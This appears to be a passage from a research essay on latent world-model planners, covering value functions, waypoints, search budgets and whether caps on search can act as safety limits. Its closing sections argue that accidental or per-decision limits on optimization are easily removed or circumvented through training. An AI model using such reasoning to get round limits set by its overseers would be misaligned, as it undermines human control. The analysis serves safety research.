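A planner with a short horizon can still account for the distant future if it has a value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and action. TD-MPC2 scores a plan of $H$ steps by

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat r_h \;+\; \gamma^H\,\hat Q(\hat z_H, a_H),$$

where $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$, $\hat Q$ is the value function and $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards. The policy chooses the last action, $a_H$. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) scores plans in the same way.

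An exact value function would eliminate the horizon error, as happens when the cost is the exact number of steps remaining, but real value functions are inexact. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, note that TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return its policy would get, and that this policy is much weaker than the planner on hard tasks such as simulated humanoid running. The planner therefore evaluates distant states by the return a weaker controller would get from them. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) changes how the value function learns and how the planner uses it. On a difficult balancing task, removing the change to the learning target cut the average score from 387 to 186, but scores varied widely between training runs.

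A search can also exploit errors in the value function, which is another learned network. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced MuZero's guided search with one that tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed even when they used the real simulator in place of the learned model. They suggest that the value estimates are least accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes, so a search that tries those actions encounters the errors.

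For safety, the main effect is that a short horizon no longer limits which consequences can influence a planner's choices. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value. A system that simulates three steps can then choose a move because its value function predicts a reward much later. It can only account for later consequences that its value function has learned to predict, so this ability depends on training more than on search.

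### Nearer targets and longer predictions

*Aim Short to Reach Far* proves that perfect search and perfect prediction are not enough when a planner aims at a distant goal. In its example, a state moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ toward the goal at $s=2$, and a plan can raise $s$ by at most 0.625. The squared distance to the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2.$$

At $s=-1$ this is 18, and every possible move raises it. The longest move, to $s=-0.375$, raises it to 20.5. A perfect planner therefore stays at $s=-1$ forever. Six waypoints along the curve would lead it to the goal.

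The same paper gives LeWM such waypoints without any new training. Its method searches the model's recorded trajectories for a segment that starts near the current state and ends near the goal, then uses an early frame from that segment as the target. With goals 100 to 150 actions away, this raised CEM's average success rate from 9.2% to 59.8%. Two rounds of search toward a waypoint did better than thirty toward the final goal on all four tasks. However, the method requires the number of steps to the goal as an input.

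A network can also generate the waypoints. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) trained one on successful Push-T demonstrations to predict the embedding 25 steps ahead, then used CEM to find the actions that lead there. On problems 75 steps long, success rose from 3.52% with LeWM alone to 91.80%. From random starting positions, it rose from 0% to 82.42%. Allowing more than about 250 steps per episode didn't help further, and Masip and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to bad waypoints rather than too little planning. Their system receives no goal image and heads for the result its demonstrations have in common, so redirecting it requires new demonstrations.

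Predicting several steps at once addresses model error. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to take a series of actions and predict the final embedding directly. To predict ten steps ahead, a single-step predictor has to use its own output as input nine times, and errors can accumulate each time. A predictor that jumps five steps does this only once, although each jump is harder to predict than a single step. Du and colleagues report an average improvement of 13% over LeWM, with the largest gains on tasks that require long plans.

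### Why searches may stay small

One good reason to expect planners to keep scoring few plans per decision is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence the search has to cover. No robot's computer will draw enough samples between two movements to find a very rare plan in a single update. But the required number depends on where the search starts. If a trained network's proposals leave only five bits of divergence to cover, about 32 samples are enough.

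Time can also limit search. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per decision, and if its planner takes longer, the situation may have changed by the time it acts. Sun and colleagues' search over 9,000 candidates took about 1.48 seconds, and TD-MPC2's 27 milliseconds would also be too slow. LeWAM's planner averages 52.5 plans per second, or about 19 milliseconds each, but it runs on an H100, a processor built for data centers. A system that schedules deliveries or runs a factory might have minutes for each decision.

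Goh and colleagues use a fast network for familiar states and run the full planner only when the current embedding is unusual. When they disturbed the simulated bodies, this combination kept 95% of the planner's return and took half the time per decision. The strongest search therefore happens in unfamiliar situations, where the world model may also be least reliable.

Another reason the limits may last is that success levels off as the search budget grows. The smaller budgets that Li and colleagues accepted would let a developer save most of the computation with little loss of success. Some of this leveling off comes from easy tests. Fu and colleagues found that under the usual success criterion for Cube, a controller that does nothing solves 42.7% of problems with goals 25 steps away. When they added a check on the gripper's position, this fell to 2.7%.

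Too much search can make results worse. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents up to 625 simulations per decision, though most had trained with 50 or fewer. At 625, the median reward was 4.7 percentage points below the usual level. A developer who sees such a decline will reduce the number of simulations.

All four pressures affect the number of candidates, but none gives developers a reason to accept lower success. Li and colleagues required even their smaller budgets to preserve nearly all the success. A planner with such a budget would reach a harmful goal almost as reliably as one with a larger budget.

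### Why the shortfall is likely to shrink

Customers pay for robots that finish their tasks, and in papers on latent planning, researchers measure progress by success and speed. They welcome a weaker search when it saves time, but not as a goal in itself, so developers have a reason to strengthen the search whenever its weakness lowers success.

Some fixes don't need a new world model. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) kept LeWM's encoder and predictor unchanged, but replaced the planner and added a network that reads the final state from the embedding. Average success on the four standard tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, while planning time per trial rose only from 1.20 to 1.28 seconds.

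Repairs to the world model make more search worthwhile. After Tian and colleagues corrected the Wall data, a full search lost few of the problems it had already solved. Adversarial world modeling and the round-trip check are partial repairs of the same kind. Researchers are also working on models that correct themselves in use. The NYU CDS newsletter *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that lets a world model respond to its own mismatches while it plans.

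Planners will probably score fewer candidates per decision and reach their goals more often. This has already happened on LeWM's standard tasks, where 384 candidates sampled around a trained proposal do better than 9,000 drawn from noise. The shortfall from the ideal maximizer will probably last longest on tasks that nobody has demonstrated, since the strongest proposals and waypoints come from recorded behavior. Long tasks whose steps must be done in a particular order, such as Puzzle, also remain hard.

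### The search that training has already done

A search over 384 plans sounds weak. Whether it is depends on the base distribution. Let $p$ be random noise, $\pi$ the distribution of a trained policy's proposals and $q$ the distribution of the plans that the search returns. For any plan $a$,

$$\log_2\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} = \log_2\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)} + \log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose a successful plan has a probability of one in a billion under noise, 50% under the policy and 99% after the search. The search then contributes about 1 bit and training about 29. Someone who measured only the search would conclude that the system barely optimizes, although it almost always finds a successful plan and noise almost never would.

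*Aim Short to Reach Far* gives an extreme case of limited search, in which one version of its planner retrieves eight recorded action sequences and uses the world model to choose one. Choosing one of eight can make an option at most eight times as likely, which is 3 bits. This planner solved 83.8% of long-distance problems, compared with 26.6% for LeWM's own planner. Most of this success came from the recordings, because executing the closest one solved 83.0%. Choosing with the model helped more when the researchers displaced the starting position, raising success from 65.6% to 72.3%.

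MuZero provided early evidence that search can provide most of its benefit during training. When Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search but tested them without it, the agents reached a median of 90.3% of full MuZero's score, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. In a separate comparison, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Go was an exception, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) also found that longer searches improve play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

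Newer results are mixed. Without search, TD-MPC2's success rate drops by two points on Metaworld, but its return drops by almost a third on DMControl. The difference from MuZero may arise because MuZero's policy learns to imitate its search, while TD-MPC2's policy learns to choose actions with high estimated value. When Wang and colleagues trained TD-MPC2's policy to imitate the planner, the policy and planner moved closer together, and the planner improved because the policy gave it better proposals for its next search.

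Imitation alone doesn't always replace search. Goh and colleagues trained a small network on a fixed set of the planner's decisions. It matched the planner on Metaworld, with 87% success, but earned a return of only 623 on DMControl. Such a network can't recover once it reaches states missing from its training set. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by repeating planning and imitation throughout training. This used to take a lot of computation, because similar methods replan for nearly every training sample, but theirs replans for only 0.8% of them.

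A cap on the search in each decision would not limit the total, because repeating the cycle can turn many weak searches into a strong one. Suppose the planner picks at random from the best eighth of the policy's proposals, and the policy then learns to reproduce those picks exactly. After ten cycles, the policy draws from the best billionth of its original proposals, although each search contributed only 3 bits. Real policies copy less exactly, and errors in the model can send the process in the wrong direction.

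How much reassurance a small search provides also depends on how the policy was trained. If the policy accurately imitates safe human demonstrations, choosing the best of 32 proposals makes any harmful proposal at most 32 times as likely as it was for the humans. LeWAM's gradient steps remove this bound because they can turn a proposal into one the policy would never make. LeWAM penalizes large changes, which discourages this but doesn't prevent it. If the policy instead learned to maximize a value function, training has already favored actions that the function overrates or whose harms it leaves out. A small search would then add little optimization only because training had already done most of it.

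### Deployment in late 2026

Nearly all the evidence about latent planners comes from simulators. Fu and colleagues note that DINO-WM and LeWM were tested for control only in simulation, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC has planned on physical robots. Their own LeWAM controlled a physical robot by executing its policy directly, without planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established method that learns from demonstrations.

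LeCun has left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts its first funding round at a reported $1 billion. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. In September, AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AMI's products will search for actions in a latent model, or how hard they will search.

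Other companies use the term "world model" for different products. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images and video, reconstructs scenes in 3D and simulates them. Engineers can use such simulations to develop robots, but Atlas's release is not evidence that anyone has deployed a latent planner.

### Accidental and enforced limits

Two trucks may both be unable to exceed 80 kilometers an hour, one because its engine is weak and the other because it has a sealed speed limiter on a powerful engine. Installing a better engine would make only the first truck faster.

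Most limits on latent planners, such as poor starting samples, misleading distances, model errors and slow hardware, were not added for safety. Researchers treat them as defects and publish ways to remove them.

Developers set some of the limits themselves, to improve results or save time. INTACT samples close to its network's plan, LeWAM penalizes large changes to its proposals, and many planners clip their actions to a fixed range. Anyone running the code can change these settings, and developers will when a different value works better.

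None of the papers on these planners describes an enforced limit, which would need a stated safety purpose, a threshold based on evidence about where harm begins, and someone to check that developers keep to it. The obvious candidate, a cap on the number of plans scored per decision, would do little. A cap of 9,000 would allow INTACT's 384 candidates, LeWAM's 192 and the eight recorded sequences, even though all three planners outperform the CEM search that scores all 9,000.

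To last, a limit would have to cover the whole system, including the source of the proposals, the value function and any search during training. A quantilizer's bound comes closest, but only if the trusted base distribution stays fixed while developers retrain the policy. Quantilizing would also make the system less successful at ordinary tasks, so a developer who adopted it alone would be at a disadvantage against competitors. A lasting limit would therefore probably need either customers who demand it or a rule that binds all developers.
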